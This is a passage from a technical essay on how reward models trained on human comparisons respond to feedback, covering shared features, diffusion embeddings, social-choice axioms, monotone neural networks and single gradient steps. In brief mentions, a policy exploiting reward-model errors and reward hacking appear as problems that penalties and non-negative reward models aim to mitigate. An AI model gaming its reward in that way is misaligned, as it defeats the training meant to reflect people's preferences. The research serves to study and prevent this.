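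Dominance alone would not be enough. Suppose that replacing z with y gains −1, −3 or 2 when the gap is −2, 0 or 2. If gaps of −2 and 2 are equally likely, switching gains 0.5 on average. Moving the probability from −2 to 0 shifts the distribution upward in the sense of dominance but lowers the average gain to −0.5. A Bradley-Terry win cannot cause this reversal, because it multiplies the density of the gap by an increasing function. Starting from equal probabilities for all three gaps, it raises the average gain from −0.67 to 0.09, and the best decision switches to y. If u instead has increasing differences, dominance is sufficient, because d(s) is then increasing.

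Athey also showed that averaging preserves log-supermodularity. If a positive payoff and the density of the unknowns are both log-supermodular in the choices, parameters and unknowns together, the average payoff is log-supermodular in the choices and parameters.

These theorems assume that people maximise an average. Some developers instead subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from each score, to discourage a policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. Favourable evidence can then lower the penalised score. Suppose a response scores 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. Its mean minus its standard deviation is −0.9. A judgment that is ten times as likely if the score is 10 as if it is 0 raises the mean from 0.1 to 0.9, but it also raises the standard deviation from 1.0 to 2.9, so the difference falls to −2.0. A low percentile of the score would be safer, because it never falls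 when the whole distribution shifts up.

### Learners with a wrong model

The results about the posterior describe only how the learner updates, so they hold whether or not annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. Long-run behaviour is harder to predict when the model is wrong and the learner's actions affect the data it receives. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* studies the steady states of such a process. In a steady state, the learner acts optimally given its beliefs, and those beliefs have settled on whichever wrong model best fits the resulting data.

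These steady states are probability distributions and, like the policies in the earlier example about accuracy and politeness, generally do not form a lattice under stochastic dominance. The paper therefore uses fixed-point theorems that do not require a lattice. It assumes complementarity between states and actions, a unique best-fitting parameter, and single crossing in the measure of misfit. Under these assumptions, a change that favors higher actions at every belief raises the lowest and highest parameters that the learner can infer in a steady state.

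In one of its examples, an agent's estimate of its own ability depends on the cost of high effort. The agent succeeds for certain with high effort. With low effort, the probability of success is 80% after a success and 50% after a failure, but the agent believes that this probability depends only on its ability. In the steady state that the paper examines, the agent's estimate is 1 − c, where c is the cost of high effort. Raising the cost from 0.3 to 0.4 therefore lowers the estimate from 0.7 to 0.6, although the agent is as able as before. A similar loop could arise in RLHF when annotators compare responses from the current policy. A change in the KL penalty would change which responses they see, and could therefore shift the learned reward even if their preferences stayed the same.

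## Scores computed from shared features

When each response has its own free score, training on a comparison always raises the preferred response's score, but these scores don't generalise to responses that nobody has compared. A useful reward model therefore computes scores from shared features, and the preferred response's score then may not rise, even when the model is linear.

### One weight for two responses

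In the opening example, which Fageot and colleagues published in 2025, A and B have the feature values 1 and 2, so they score w and 2w and the gap is −w. Under the Gaussian law with a unit prior, a judgment of strength 1 for A gives the loss

w²/2 + (−w)²/2 − 1 · (−w) = w² + w.

This is lowest at w = −0.5, so A falls to −0.5 and B to −1. C depends on a different feature, so it stays at 0 and overtakes A.

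The gap still rose, as Bareilles and colleagues prove it must for much more general models. The inference also makes some sense. If the feature counts emojis, the annotator chose A, which has one emoji, over a response with two. That is evidence against emojis, and therefore against A. But an annotator who simply likes A can't know that choosing it will count as evidence against it.

### The condition on inner products

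Let x_y be the embedding of response y and β the vector of weights, so that y scores β · x_y, and let the penalty be |β|²/(2σ²). Two matrices determine how the scores respond to feedback:

- **X** has the entry σ² x_y · x_z for each pair of responses. In Bayesian terms, it is the covariance matrix of the scores before any feedback.
- **K** is what the existing comparisons add to the Hessian in the scores. As with free scores, every row of this part sums to zero and no off-diagonal entry is positive. Such a matrix is a Laplacian.

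Strengthening the judgment for y over z pushes the weights in the direction x_y − x_z. Solving for the change in the weights and converting it back into scores gives

rates of change = N · (e_y − e_z), where N = (I + XK)⁻¹X.

If X is invertible, N = (X⁻¹ + K)⁻¹. The score of y does not fall if N_yy ≥ N_yz. The same test applies to free scores, where X is σ² times the identity matrix.

Before any comparisons, N equals X, and the test becomes x_y · x_y ≥ x_y · x_z. When the annotator prefers A to B, the two sides are 1 and 2, so the test fails. If the annotator had preferred B, the two sides would have been 4 and 2, and B's score would have risen. The test fails when the winner has a short embedding and the loser has a long one that points in a similar direction.

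Fageot and colleagues show that when there are only two responses, passing this test in both directions is enough for any number of comparisons. Two embeddings of equal length always pass. If one is twice as long as the other, they pass only if the angle between them is at least 60°. If their lengths are 10 and 11, the angle must be at least about 25°.

They also solve the case of many responses with one feature, where the guarantee holds only if all positive feature values are equal and all negative values are equal. Some values can also be zero. So a single feature can record whether a response has a quality, but not how much of it.

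With more responses and features, earlier comparisons can make a response's score fall when feedback favours it. One of their counterexamples can be illustrated with a polite response, an accurate one and one that is both, scored by a model with one weight for each quality. Annotators have compared every pair once. An annotator then strengthens the judgment for the polite response over the one that is both. These two differ only in accuracy, so the weight on accuracy falls, by 3/8 per unit of feedback. The earlier comparison between the polite response and the accurate one links the two weights, so the weight on politeness also falls, by 1/8, and the polite response's score falls by the same amount. If the model had only one of the two weights, that score would not have fallen.

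In a neural network, the gradients of the scores take the place of the embeddings, and similar inner products matter.

### Good embeddings and diffusion embeddings

Fageot and colleagues call an embedding good if N_yy ≥ N_yz for every pair of responses and every Laplacian K, and therefore for every possible dataset. They prove that a linear model with a good embedding is monotone under any root law. The winner's score never falls when annotators strengthen a judgment in its favour or add a new one of maximum strength. The loser's score never rises in either case, because the condition also holds with the two responses swapped.

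Since nobody can check every K, the paper also defines a narrower class. A super-Laplacian matrix is symmetric, with no positive off-diagonal entries and a positive sum in every row. An embedding is a diffusion embedding if, for every λ > 0, adding λ to the diagonal of the matrix of inner products gives a matrix whose inverse is super-Laplacian. The main theorem is that diffusion embeddings guarantee monotonicity. The proof has five steps:

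1. Phase in the new feedback gradually, and write the total change in y's score as the integral of its rate of change.
2. At each point, this rate is N_yy − N_yz times a factor that is never negative for the two kinds of feedback above.
3. N is the inverse of X⁻¹ + K. Adding a Laplacian to a super-Laplacian matrix gives another super-Laplacian matrix.
4. In the inverse of a super-Laplacian matrix, the largest entry in each row is on the diagonal. The random-walk argument for free scores proves this.
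5. If X has no inverse, add λ to its diagonal and let λ shrink to zero.

The name comes from a comparison with heat. Each response is like a block of metal whose temperature is its score, in a room at temperature zero. The off-diagonal entries of the super-Laplacian matrix determine how easily heat flows between two blocks, and the row sums determine how fast each block loses heat to the room. Feedback for y over z pumps heat from z into y. Heat then spreads from y to the other blocks, but y can never end up colder than it was before. In the example with A and B, the row sum for B is negative when λ is below 1, so B would have to gain heat from the room as it got hotter, which doesn't happen with real blocks.

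The lattice argument for free scores also applies to diffusion embeddings. A quadratic penalty with a super-Laplacian matrix splits into a penalty on each score and a penalty on the squared difference between each pair of scores. Each pairwise penalty has the same effect as a Gaussian judgment that the two responses are equally good. A diffusion embedding is therefore equivalent to a free-score model with some extra judgments of equality, or to a limit of such models. If we measure every score relative to y's, Topkis's theorem gives the same stronger conclusion as before, that y's score does not fall relative to any competitor's.

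Developers can also add such links directly. The paper's model allows an extra penalty on score differences between responses that developers believe to be similar, and the theorem holds for any choice of these links. When scores are free, the links let feedback on one response change the scores of similar responses that nobody has compared.

Diffusion embeddings are a restrictive class. The inverse of a super-Laplacian matrix has no negative entries, so the embeddings of two responses can't have a negative inner product. This excludes two embeddings that point in opposite directions, even though they are good. The condition also applies to the whole set of responses, so a developer who wants a guarantee for future responses needs to know that the embeddings of those responses will meet it too.

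### Videos grouped by channel

The main practical example is a one-hot encoding, which records each response's group. Suppose a platform scores each video as its channel's score plus a part specific to the video, which comes from a private feature of size s. Fageot and colleagues prove that the resulting embedding is a diffusion embedding for any s.

Let P and Q be videos on one channel and R and S videos on another, with s = 1 and unit priors. The covariance matrix for P and Q has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its inverse, with rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3), is super-Laplacian. If an annotator prefers P to R with strength 1, P rises to 0.4 and R falls to −0.4. Q also rises to 0.2 and S falls to −0.2, although nobody has compared them. If the annotator prefers P to Q instead, P rises by 1/3, Q falls by 1/3 and the channel's score stays the same.

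The guarantee can disappear if the platform also groups videos by topic. In a five-video example from Fageot and colleagues, the first three videos share a group under one classification, and the last three share a group under another. Annotators have compared video 2 with each of the others and video 1 with video 5. Strengthening the judgment for video 2 over video 3 lowers video 2's score by about 0.05 per unit. All five embeddings have the same length, so equal lengths rule out such a drop only when there are two responses.

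### A private feature for each response

Private features can also repair the example with A and B. If each response gets its own feature of size s, with a unit prior on its weight, the inner products become 1 + s² for A with itself and 2 for A with B. The test is then 1 + s² ≥ 2, so A rises once s exceeds 1. After one judgment of strength 1 for A, the scores are:

| Size of private feature, s | A | B | Uncompared response with shared feature 1 |
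|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.60 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.40 | −0.55 | −0.05 |

The last column shows that the model learns less about other responses as s grows, because A's win changes the weights on A's and B's private features more and the weight on the feature they share less. A developer would need 1 + 2s² such judgments, each on a different pair with features 1 and 2, to move the shared weight to −0.5. That is nine judgments at s = 2, and one without private features.

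Fageot and colleagues prove that, for any embedding and any fixed pattern of comparisons, the guarantee holds again if the shared features are small enough relative to the private ones. How small they must be depends on the comparisons and the number of responses, so the result does not give one setting that is safe for all future data.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes another possible drawback of telling responses apart. It splits a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as identical, and it shrinks as the embedding gets richer. The other comes from preferences that no single score can represent, such as a cycle in which y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, each two-thirds of the time. A richer embedding exposes more of these cycles. On three real preference datasets,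 the total avoidable loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

Extra features don't make the best possible fit worse, because a flexible enough model can ignore them. In the paper's example of a cycle, the best total is about 0.057 per pair whether the model is given one feature or two. The second feature only moves loss from the first part of the total to the second. A higher total with more features must therefore come from limits on the model, the data or the training.

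### How often random embeddings qualify

Fageot and colleagues drew random Gaussian embeddings for 2 to 15 responses and 1 to 15 features. Good embeddings were more likely when features outnumbered responses, and much less likely when responses greatly outnumbered features. Adding a private feature for each response made good embeddings considerably more common.

The pattern arises because random embeddings with many features have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular, which makes X close to the matrix for free scores. A reward model for language has thousands of features but must score far more responses than that, which is the unfavourable case. However, its embeddings are not random, and the simulations cover at most 15 responses.

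The paper also compared three models on simulated data with 25 responses and 500 comparisons. One model had only free scores, one had only shared features, and one had both. The combined model had the lowest error. The free-score model did relatively well when there were few features, and the shared-feature model when there were many. In a second simulation, with 20 responses in 10 groups, knowing the groups greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy.

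Both simulations favoured the winning model because the data were generated under its assumptions. The second is more relevant to the guarantee because its one-hot embedding is certain to be monotone, while the random embeddings in the first may not be.

### Changing the feedback instead of the features

Ratings avoid the problem if the threshold for a good rating is fixed. The new term in the loss then depends only on the score of y, so the two inequalities used to prove the gap theorem apply directly to that score. If training finds the global minimum, a higher rating for y cannot lower y's score, whatever the architecture.

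A learned threshold, as in the 2026 model by Fageot and colleagues, removes this guarantee. Raising a response's rating still cannot reduce its score relative to the threshold, but it can lower the score itself. Suppose annotators have rated B twice and A once, with Gaussian ratings and unit priors on the shared weight and the threshold. Raising A's rating by one unit lowers the threshold by 0.33 and A's score by 0.07. The ratings of B tie the threshold to B's score, so a higher rating for A works partly like a comparison of A with B.

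### Combining the preferences of many people

Shared features cause a related problem when annotators disagree. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study it with a model they call linear social choice. Each person ranks the responses according to their own linear reward, and a rule has to combine these rankings into one linear reward. They test rules against two main axioms:

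- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers y to z, the combined reward ranks y above z.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and a linear reward can produce it, the rule outputs that ranking.

Ge and colleagues prove that minimising any of the standard convex losses, including Bradley-Terry and hinge, violates both axioms. Bradley-Terry with free scores satisfies Pareto optimality, so shared features cause that failure, as they do for monotonicity.

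Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a single voter and a weight vector of length 1. The options a, b and c are at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01). The voter's own weights are proportional to (0.1, 1), so the voter ranks a first, c second and b last. The weights (1, 0) give a total Bradley-Terry loss of about 1.32, but they put c below b. The best weights that do not put c below b have a loss of about 1.50. Because c and b are so close together, ranking them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss, and the fit uses its limited length to separate a from the other two. With several voters, disagreement has the same effect as a limit on length, because large gaps add a lot of loss when some voters hold the opposite view.

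This is consistent with the gap theorem, because even unanimous votes for c over b may not raise the gap enough to put c ahead.

More expressive reward models can still violate Pareto optimality, which requires the fitted reward to respect every unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy construct violations for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded weights. They also show that linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions in the embedding space uniformly and the two embeddings in every comparison are the same distance apart, although majority consistency still fails.

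Such data would not stop A's score from falling in the one-weight example. Under the Gaussian law, uniform comparisons add equal curvature in every direction, so the weights still move along x_A − x_B, and A's score changes in proportion to 1 − 2 = −1. Rescaling the comparison to unit length has no effect, because the embeddings of A and B are already a distance of 1 apart.

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) instead add a separate correction to each response's score, in effect giving each response a private feature. They find the smallest total correction that satisfies both axioms. They deploy only the linear part, because nobody can calculate the correction for an unseen response. A second version of the method also penalises the linear part for each pair it gets wrong. They tested the method on rankings of 2,000 statements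 from an experiment on group deliberation. The linear part contradicted 1.4% of the unanimous and majority preferences, compared with 17.5% for a linear Bradley-Terry model. These figures are for the rankings used in fitting, so they do not measure how well the method generalises.

Neither of these 2026 papers includes monotonicity among its axioms, but Ge and colleagues include a version called winner monotonicity. Under this axiom, a response that is ranked first stays first if someone moves it up in their own ranking. A regularised linear fit to comparisons can violate this. Suppose A and B have feature values 1 and 2 on one weight, and C and D have values 1 and 2 on another. A beats B with strength 0.8, and C beats D with strength 1. Under the Gaussian law with unit priors, A is first with a score of −0.4, and C scores −0.5. Raising the strength of A's win to 1.2 lowers A's score to −0.6,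 which puts C first.

Ge and colleagues' rule satisfies both main axioms and winner monotonicity. It first counts how many other responses each response beats by majority vote. It then fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that some linear reward can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the highest count. Winner monotonicity holds because moving the first-place response up in someone's ranking cannot raise any other response's count, and can create new unanimous preferences only in its favour. However, this guarantee covers only the first-place response's rank, not its score.

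Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, apply monotonicity to the policy, so that moving a response up in people's rankings must not lower its probability. RLHF without a KL penalty satisfies this axiom, but Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average, does not. Kim and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies it and also gives each group's favourite response a probability related to the group's size. Their axioms treat responses as alternatives with no shared features, so they do not rule out a fall like A's.

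## Lattice conditions applied to neural networks

A linear reward model uses fixed features, but a neural reward model also learns its features, so its scores contain products of weights from different layers. These products are enough to violate the conditions of Topkis's theorem.

### The smallest network

Consider a network with one input x, one hidden unit and no activation function. It multiplies x by a weight u and the result by a weight v, so its output is uvx. We fit it to a target y, such as an annotator's rating, by maximising −(uvx − y)²/2. At x = 1 and y = 1, the cross-derivative of this objective in u and v is 1 − 2uv. While uv is below 1/2, raising one weight increases the gain from raising the other. At a perfect fit uv is 1, so the cross-derivative is −1 and the weights are substitutes.

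Two of the perfect fits are (2, 1/2) and (1/2, 2). Their join, (2, 2), gives an output of 4, and their meet, (1/2, 1/2), gives 1/4, so neither is an optimum. If the objective were supermodular, or even just quasisupermodular, the join and meet of any two optima would also be optima.

The output still rises with the target, because uv = y at every fit. The loss depends on the weights only through the output, so the one-dimensional argument for the score gap also applies to the output. It doesn't extend to the individual weights, which can fall as the target rises. When y rises from 1 to 2, for example, training could move (u, v) from (2, 1/2) to (1/2, 4), which cuts u by three quarters.

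A penalty of λ(u² + v²)/2 removes most of these ties. If 0 < λ < y, the only optima are u = v = √(y − λ) and u = v = −√(y − λ). At the positive optimum, both weights now increase with y, even though they are substitutes there whenever y > 2λ.

Comparisons have a similar effect. Suppose the preferred response has x = 1 and the rejected one has x = 0, so the reward gap is uv. Under the Bradley-Terry objective, the weights u and v are complements when this gap is below about 1.28 and substitutes when it is above. At a gap of 1.28, the model gives the preferred response a probability of about 78%.

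### Why weights have no natural order

The theorems require deciding in advance which direction is "up" for each weight, and symmetries make this hard. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) surveys the many ways to change a network's weights without changing the function it computes. One is to reorder the hidden units. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this doesn't change the function because the output is a sum over the units, which is the same in any order.

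Another symmetry applies to ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. The same kind of rescaling produces the ties between (2, 1/2) and (1/2, 2).

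Quasisupermodularity can't hold for any useful network, at least under an order that treats all hidden units alike, because reordering the units in a layer doesn't change the network's output. Every reordering of an optimal network is therefore also optimal. The join of these reorderings gives every unit the largest value that any unit had for each weight, so all the units become identical. If the objective were quasisupermodular, this network would be optimal too, and a layer of a thousand different units would fit no better than a thousand copies of one unit. A developer could avoid this problem by choosing different directions for different units, but random initial weights determine which unit learns which function, so nobody can choose those directions in advance.

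The assumption of exact optimisation is a problem, as it was for the score gap, but the feasible set is not. The theorem also holds for the best points within a small box around the trained weights, and such a box can exclude the reordered copies. In the smallest network, however, complementarity fails around the fit, where the box would be. Reversing the sign of v would make the weights complements, but a higher target would then push u up and −v down.

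Ties remain a problem when developers retrain from scratch. A layer of ten different units has 3,628,800 orderings, and two runs that learn the same function will probably end with different orderings. Comparing their weights one by one then does not measure the effect of the feedback.

### Scores as the choice variables

*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* recommends treating all weight vectors related by these symmetries as a single point. For a reward model, we can go further and treat the scores, which have an obvious order, as the choice variables. The feasible set is then the set of score vectors that the network can produce, and the penalty on each score vector is the smallest weight penalty among the weights that produce it.

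This set need not be a sublattice, even in a linear model. In the earlier example with a polite response, an accurate one and one that is both, the scores are a, b and a + b. The model can produce (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), but not their join, (1, 1, 1), because the third score would have to be 2. The same can happen in a neural network. If three responses have inputs 0, 1 and 2, a network with one ReLU unit can score them (1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1). Producing the join, (1, 0, 1), takes two units, because the output of one unit can't fall and then rise as the input grows.

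Suppose we fit scores to ratings by least squares, and the feasible scores form a closed convex set. George Isac proved that if the set is a sublattice, raising ratings never lowers any fitted score. Hiroki Nishimura and Efe Ok proved the converse. *Self-dual cones, generalized lattice operations and isotone projections* (Németh and Németh, 2012) describes how this guarantee fails when the set is not a sublattice, so that raising some ratings lowers a fitted score. In the polite-and-accurate model, raising the polite response's rating by 1 raises its own score by 2/3 and that of the response with both qualities by 1/3, but lowers the accurate response's score by 1/3.

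If a network is wide enough to produce any scores on its training responses, its feasible set is a lattice, and complementarity depends on the weight penalty. For linear scores, the penalty has the cross-derivatives that complementarity requires when the embedding is a diffusion embedding. For a deep network, the penalty for producing a given score vector has no simple formula to check. A comparison also pushes one score up and another down, as before.

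### Networks that are monotone in their inputs

Developers can build a different kind of monotonicity into a network. It is monotone in an input feature if its output never falls when that feature rises and the others stay the same.

The oldest method of making a network monotone is to require non-negative weights. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) traces it to work by Norman Archer and Shouhong Wang in 1993. If the activation functions also never decrease, each layer is monotone, and so is the whole network. Developers can enforce the constraint by training an unrestricted number V for each weight and using log(1 + exp(V)) as the weight.

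With ReLU units, this constraint also makes the output convex, so a reward model could not give diminishing returns to extra detail, for example. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2024) shows that no such network of any size can approximate the square root between 0 and 1 with an error below 1/8. With threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, four layers are enough to approximate any continuous monotone function. But for some of these functions, the number of units the constrained network needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, while an unrestricted network needs only polynomially many.

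*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) keeps ReLU and makes the weights non-positive instead. Each layer then reverses the direction of change, so the reversals cancel over an even number of layers, and four layers can approximate any monotone function. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) estimates how many more features a monotone network needs to preserve which inputs count as similar in an unrestricted network. It needs one extra feature for each non-monotone feature of the unrestricted network, so at most twice as many in total.

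Deep lattice networks use "lattice" in another sense, for a look-up table of values on a regular grid. *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021) explains that the network interpolates between grid points and stacks layers that each preserve monotonicity. A table is monotone if neighbouring entries are in the right order, according to *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025). With two grid points per feature, a table for 20 features has about a million entries, so designers combine many small tables instead.

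*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) introduces max-monotone networks. These compute several maxima, one over the inputs and the others over weighted sums of the inputs with non-negative weights. Each maximum goes through a monotone network with a single input, and the output is the smallest result. Max-monotone networks can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes on inputs between 0 and 1. Alavi and colleagues use them to prove that systems such as road networks never reach an unsafe state. They suit this task because traffic density has a natural order, unlike the numbers in a language model's embedding.

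Two groups have applied non-negative weights to language models. One group, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026, *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*), chooses directions in the model's internal state that have a meaning, for example by training linear probes on pairs of prompts in which one is stronger than the other, and then replaces each feed-forward layer with one that is monotone in those directions. The attention layers are unrestricted, so the whole model need not be monotone.

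*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) constrains only the final stage of a reward model. An unrestricted language model turns each response into a list of non-negative factors, and the score is their weighted sum with non-negative weights. The score is therefore monotone in the factors, but the method does not fix in advance what a factor means or how it depends on the text.

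Non-negative weights help with the order that Topkis's theorem needs. If the inputs are also non-negative, raising a weight in a ReLU network never lowers any score, so "up" means the same thing for every weight, and a higher rating pushes every weight up or not at all. But complementarity still fails, as it does at u = v = 1 in the smallest network. A comparison also still pushes a shared weight in both directions, up to raise the winner's score and down to lower the loser's.

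### Checking a trained network

A network can be monotone even if some of its weights are negative. For example, 2 · ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has slope 2 between 0 and 1 and slope 1 after that. Requiring non-negative weights would exclude this function, but a developer could instead train an ordinary network and then check whether it is monotone.

In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) use optimisation to check whether a network is monotone. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the slope with respect to a feature is a sum over the active units. They encode each unit as on or off and use a mixed-integer solver to find the lowest slope over all allowed inputs. If that slope is not negative, the network is monotone in that feature for all those inputs. Otherwise, they increase a training penalty on negative slopes tenfold and train again. For deeper networks,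 they check two layers at a time, which can reject a network that is monotone as a whole but not in every pair of layers.

The check takes less than four seconds for 100 hidden units but becomes impractical to solve exactly at around 1,000 switches. The solver can stop early, though, once it has shown that the lowest slope cannot be negative. In one certified network, 43% of the paths from monotone inputs to the output had a negative product of weights, so checking the signs of the weights alone could not have certified it.

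In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) used an automated theorem prover to search for violations of monotonicity and found many in ordinary trained networks. On a dataset about cars' fuel economy, up to half of the data points had a counterexample. Their method, COMET, corrects the output at prediction time by returning the highest output the network gives to any input with equal or lower values of the monotone features and the same values of the others. This corrected function, called the upper envelope, is always monotone.

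For a single prediction, the solver searches for only one input, which adds a few seconds. Finding the worst pair of inputs anywhere took 48 minutes for one feature. Even a few seconds would be a long delay in RLHF, where the reward model scores every response the policy samples. The envelope also weakens the guarantee about feedback, because the gap theorem applies to what training optimises, which is the network's own output and not the envelope a developer computes afterwards.

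### Networks that are supermodular in their inputs

Developers can also build supermodularity into a network. *Learning to Solve Bilevel Programs with Binary Tender* (Zhou, Jiang and Shen, 2024) does this with non-negative weights and activation functions that are convex and never decrease, such as ReLU. For a smooth activation function σ, the cross-derivative of σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) in the two inputs is w₁w₂σ″, which is never negative under these conditions. Later layers preserve the property. Weights on direct connections from the inputs to the output can have any sign, because these connections add only linear terms.

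Zhou and colleagues use the network to approximate the value of an optimisation problem nested inside another. They also feed it 1 − x for every binary input x. This lets the network represent any function of x, but its output is no longer guaranteed to be supermodular in x alone.

In a reward model, this design would make the features of a response complements, so accuracy would add more to the score of a polite response than to the score of a rude one. Applying Topkis's theorem to training instead requires the weights to be complements, meaning that the training objective is supermodular in them. The smallest network's output is supermodular in its input, as any function of a single number is, but its training objective is not supermodular in its weights u and v.

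The table gives the sizes at which researchers have tested these methods. The guarantees that cover a whole network come from models far smaller than a language model, or from systems whose inputs have a natural order.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Size tested |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, as a baseline in Liu and colleagues (2020) | Chosen input features | 8,492 to 23,112 parameters |
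| Deep lattice networks, in the same tests | Chosen input features | 27,903 to 39,949 parameters |
| Max-monotone networks, Alavi and colleagues | All inputs | Up to 13,659 inputs |
| Optimisation check, Liu and colleagues (2020) | Chosen input features | 8,492 to 23,112 parameters |
| Upper envelope, Sivaraman and colleagues | Chosen input features | Four small tabular datasets |
| Input-supermodular networks, Zhou and colleagues | Complementarity between inputs | 10 to 60 binary inputs |
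| Monotone feed-forward layers, Cooper and colleagues | Each such layer, in chosen directions | 60 million parameters |
| Non-negative reward model, Duan and colleagues | Learned factors only | 2 and 8 billion parameters |

### Monotone in a feature or in the feedback

All these methods constrain how a trained model's score changes when the response changes. Monotonicity in the sense of Bareilles and colleagues instead concerns how the trained model changes when the data change, and a model can have either property without the other.

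Suppose a reward model multiplies the number of sources a response cites by a nonnegative weight w, so the reward is monotone in the number of sources. An annotator has preferred a response with one source to one with none, with strength 2. Under the Gaussian law with a unit prior, the best weight is 1. Other annotators now compare y, which cites one source, with z, which cites two, and each prefers y with strength 1. As in the opening example, the gap between the reward of y and the reward of z is −w, so only a lower w can raise it.

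| Judgments for y over z | Weight w | Score of y | Score of z | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model is monotone in the number of sources in every row, yet each of the first two judgments in favour of y lowers y's score. As the gap theorem requires, y's score minus z's score never falls, but it stops rising at zero. Without the monotonicity constraint, the third judgment would bring w to −0.2 and put y ahead. A model that is monotone in sources can't rank y above z if the two responses differ only in their sources, however many judgments favour y.

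Duan and colleagues treat this kind of shrinkage as an advantage. In about a quarter of their test pairs, some factors would have ranked the responses wrongly on their own, and the model had learned weights close to zero for them. These small weights can reduce the influence of misleading cues such as length. But a preferred response with a high value on one of these factors also loses that part of its score.

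With free scores, by contrast, a response's score always rises when annotators strengthen a judgment in its favour, but the model can rank a response with more of a good feature below one with less.

Isotonic regression has both properties when the data are ratings. It finds the scores closest to the ratings under the rule that a response with more of a feature can't score lower. Suppose three responses, in increasing order of the feature, have ratings of 1, 3 and 2. The fitted scores are 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If an annotator raises the first rating to 4, all three scores become 3, so none of them falls. *Isotonic regression and isotonic projection* (Németh and Németh, 2015) proves that raising a rating never lowers a fitted score under any set of such ordering rules. Each rule only requires one score to be at least as high as another, and the score vectors that satisfy such rules form a sublattice.

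However, the method needs responses that can be ranked by their features. When there are many features, one response rarely scores at least as high as another on all of them, and Sivaraman and colleagues note that isotonic regression is of little use in that case.

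## What happens to the preferred response in trained models

Most of the guarantees so far compare best fits, which developers of language models rarely reach. A single gradient step is a useful starting point for explaining what they observe in training.

### One gradient step

Bareilles and colleagues work out the effect of one very small step on a single comparison of y with z, without regularisation. Let g_y be the gradient of y's score, and define g_z and g_w in the same way. The step moves the parameters along g_y − g_z, the direction in which the gap grows fastest. Up to a common positive factor, the resulting changes are:

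- **gap between y and z:** |g_y − g_z|²
- **y's own score:** |g_y|² − g_y · g_z
- **y's lead over a third response w:** (g_y − g_w) · (g_y − g_z)

The gap between the two responses' scores always rises unless the scores have identical gradients, which matches the result for local minima. Y's score rises only if its gradient has a positive inner product with the gradient of the gap. This is the same test as for a linear model that hasn't yet been trained on any comparisons, with gradients in place of embeddings. Neither condition involves the Hessian, because a plain gradient step doesn't use curvature.

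In DPO, y's score rises exactly when its probability does, so this is also the condition for y's probability to rise. *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang et al., 2025) derives it in terms of probability.

If θ is the angle between the two gradients, y's score rises when |g_y| is larger than |g_z| · cos θ. Suppose g_y has length 10 and g_z has length 12:

| Angle between gradients | Change in y | Change in z | Change in gap |
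|---|---|---|---|
| 90° (unrelated responses) | +100 | −144 | +244 |
| 45° | +15 | −59 | +74 |
| 20° (similar responses) | −13 | −31 | +18 |

When the preferred response y and the rejected response z are similar, most of what would raise y would also raise z. The step can widen the gap between them only through the small part in which they differ, and here that lowers both. As with embeddings, y falls only if z also has the longer gradient. If the lengths were swapped, y would rise at every angle, and at 20° z would rise too.

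The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens (words or word pieces), so longer responses often have larger gradients. We should therefore expect training to lower the preferred response's probability more often when that response is the shorter of two similar ones.

The gradients also change during training. Jian and colleagues tracked them in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model. At first |g_y|² − g_y · g_z was positive and the preferred response's probability rose slowly. Later the expression became negative and that probability fell. The rejected response's probability fell throughout.

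Their paper also states that the preferred response's probability minus the rejected one's can never fall in such a step. That is true of log-probabilities but not of probabilities. If the preferred response y drops from 30% to 27% and the rejected response z from 10% to 8%, their ratio rises from 3 to about 3.4, so the difference in log-probabilities grows, but the difference in probabilities shrinks from 20 points to 19.

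### The Llama experiment

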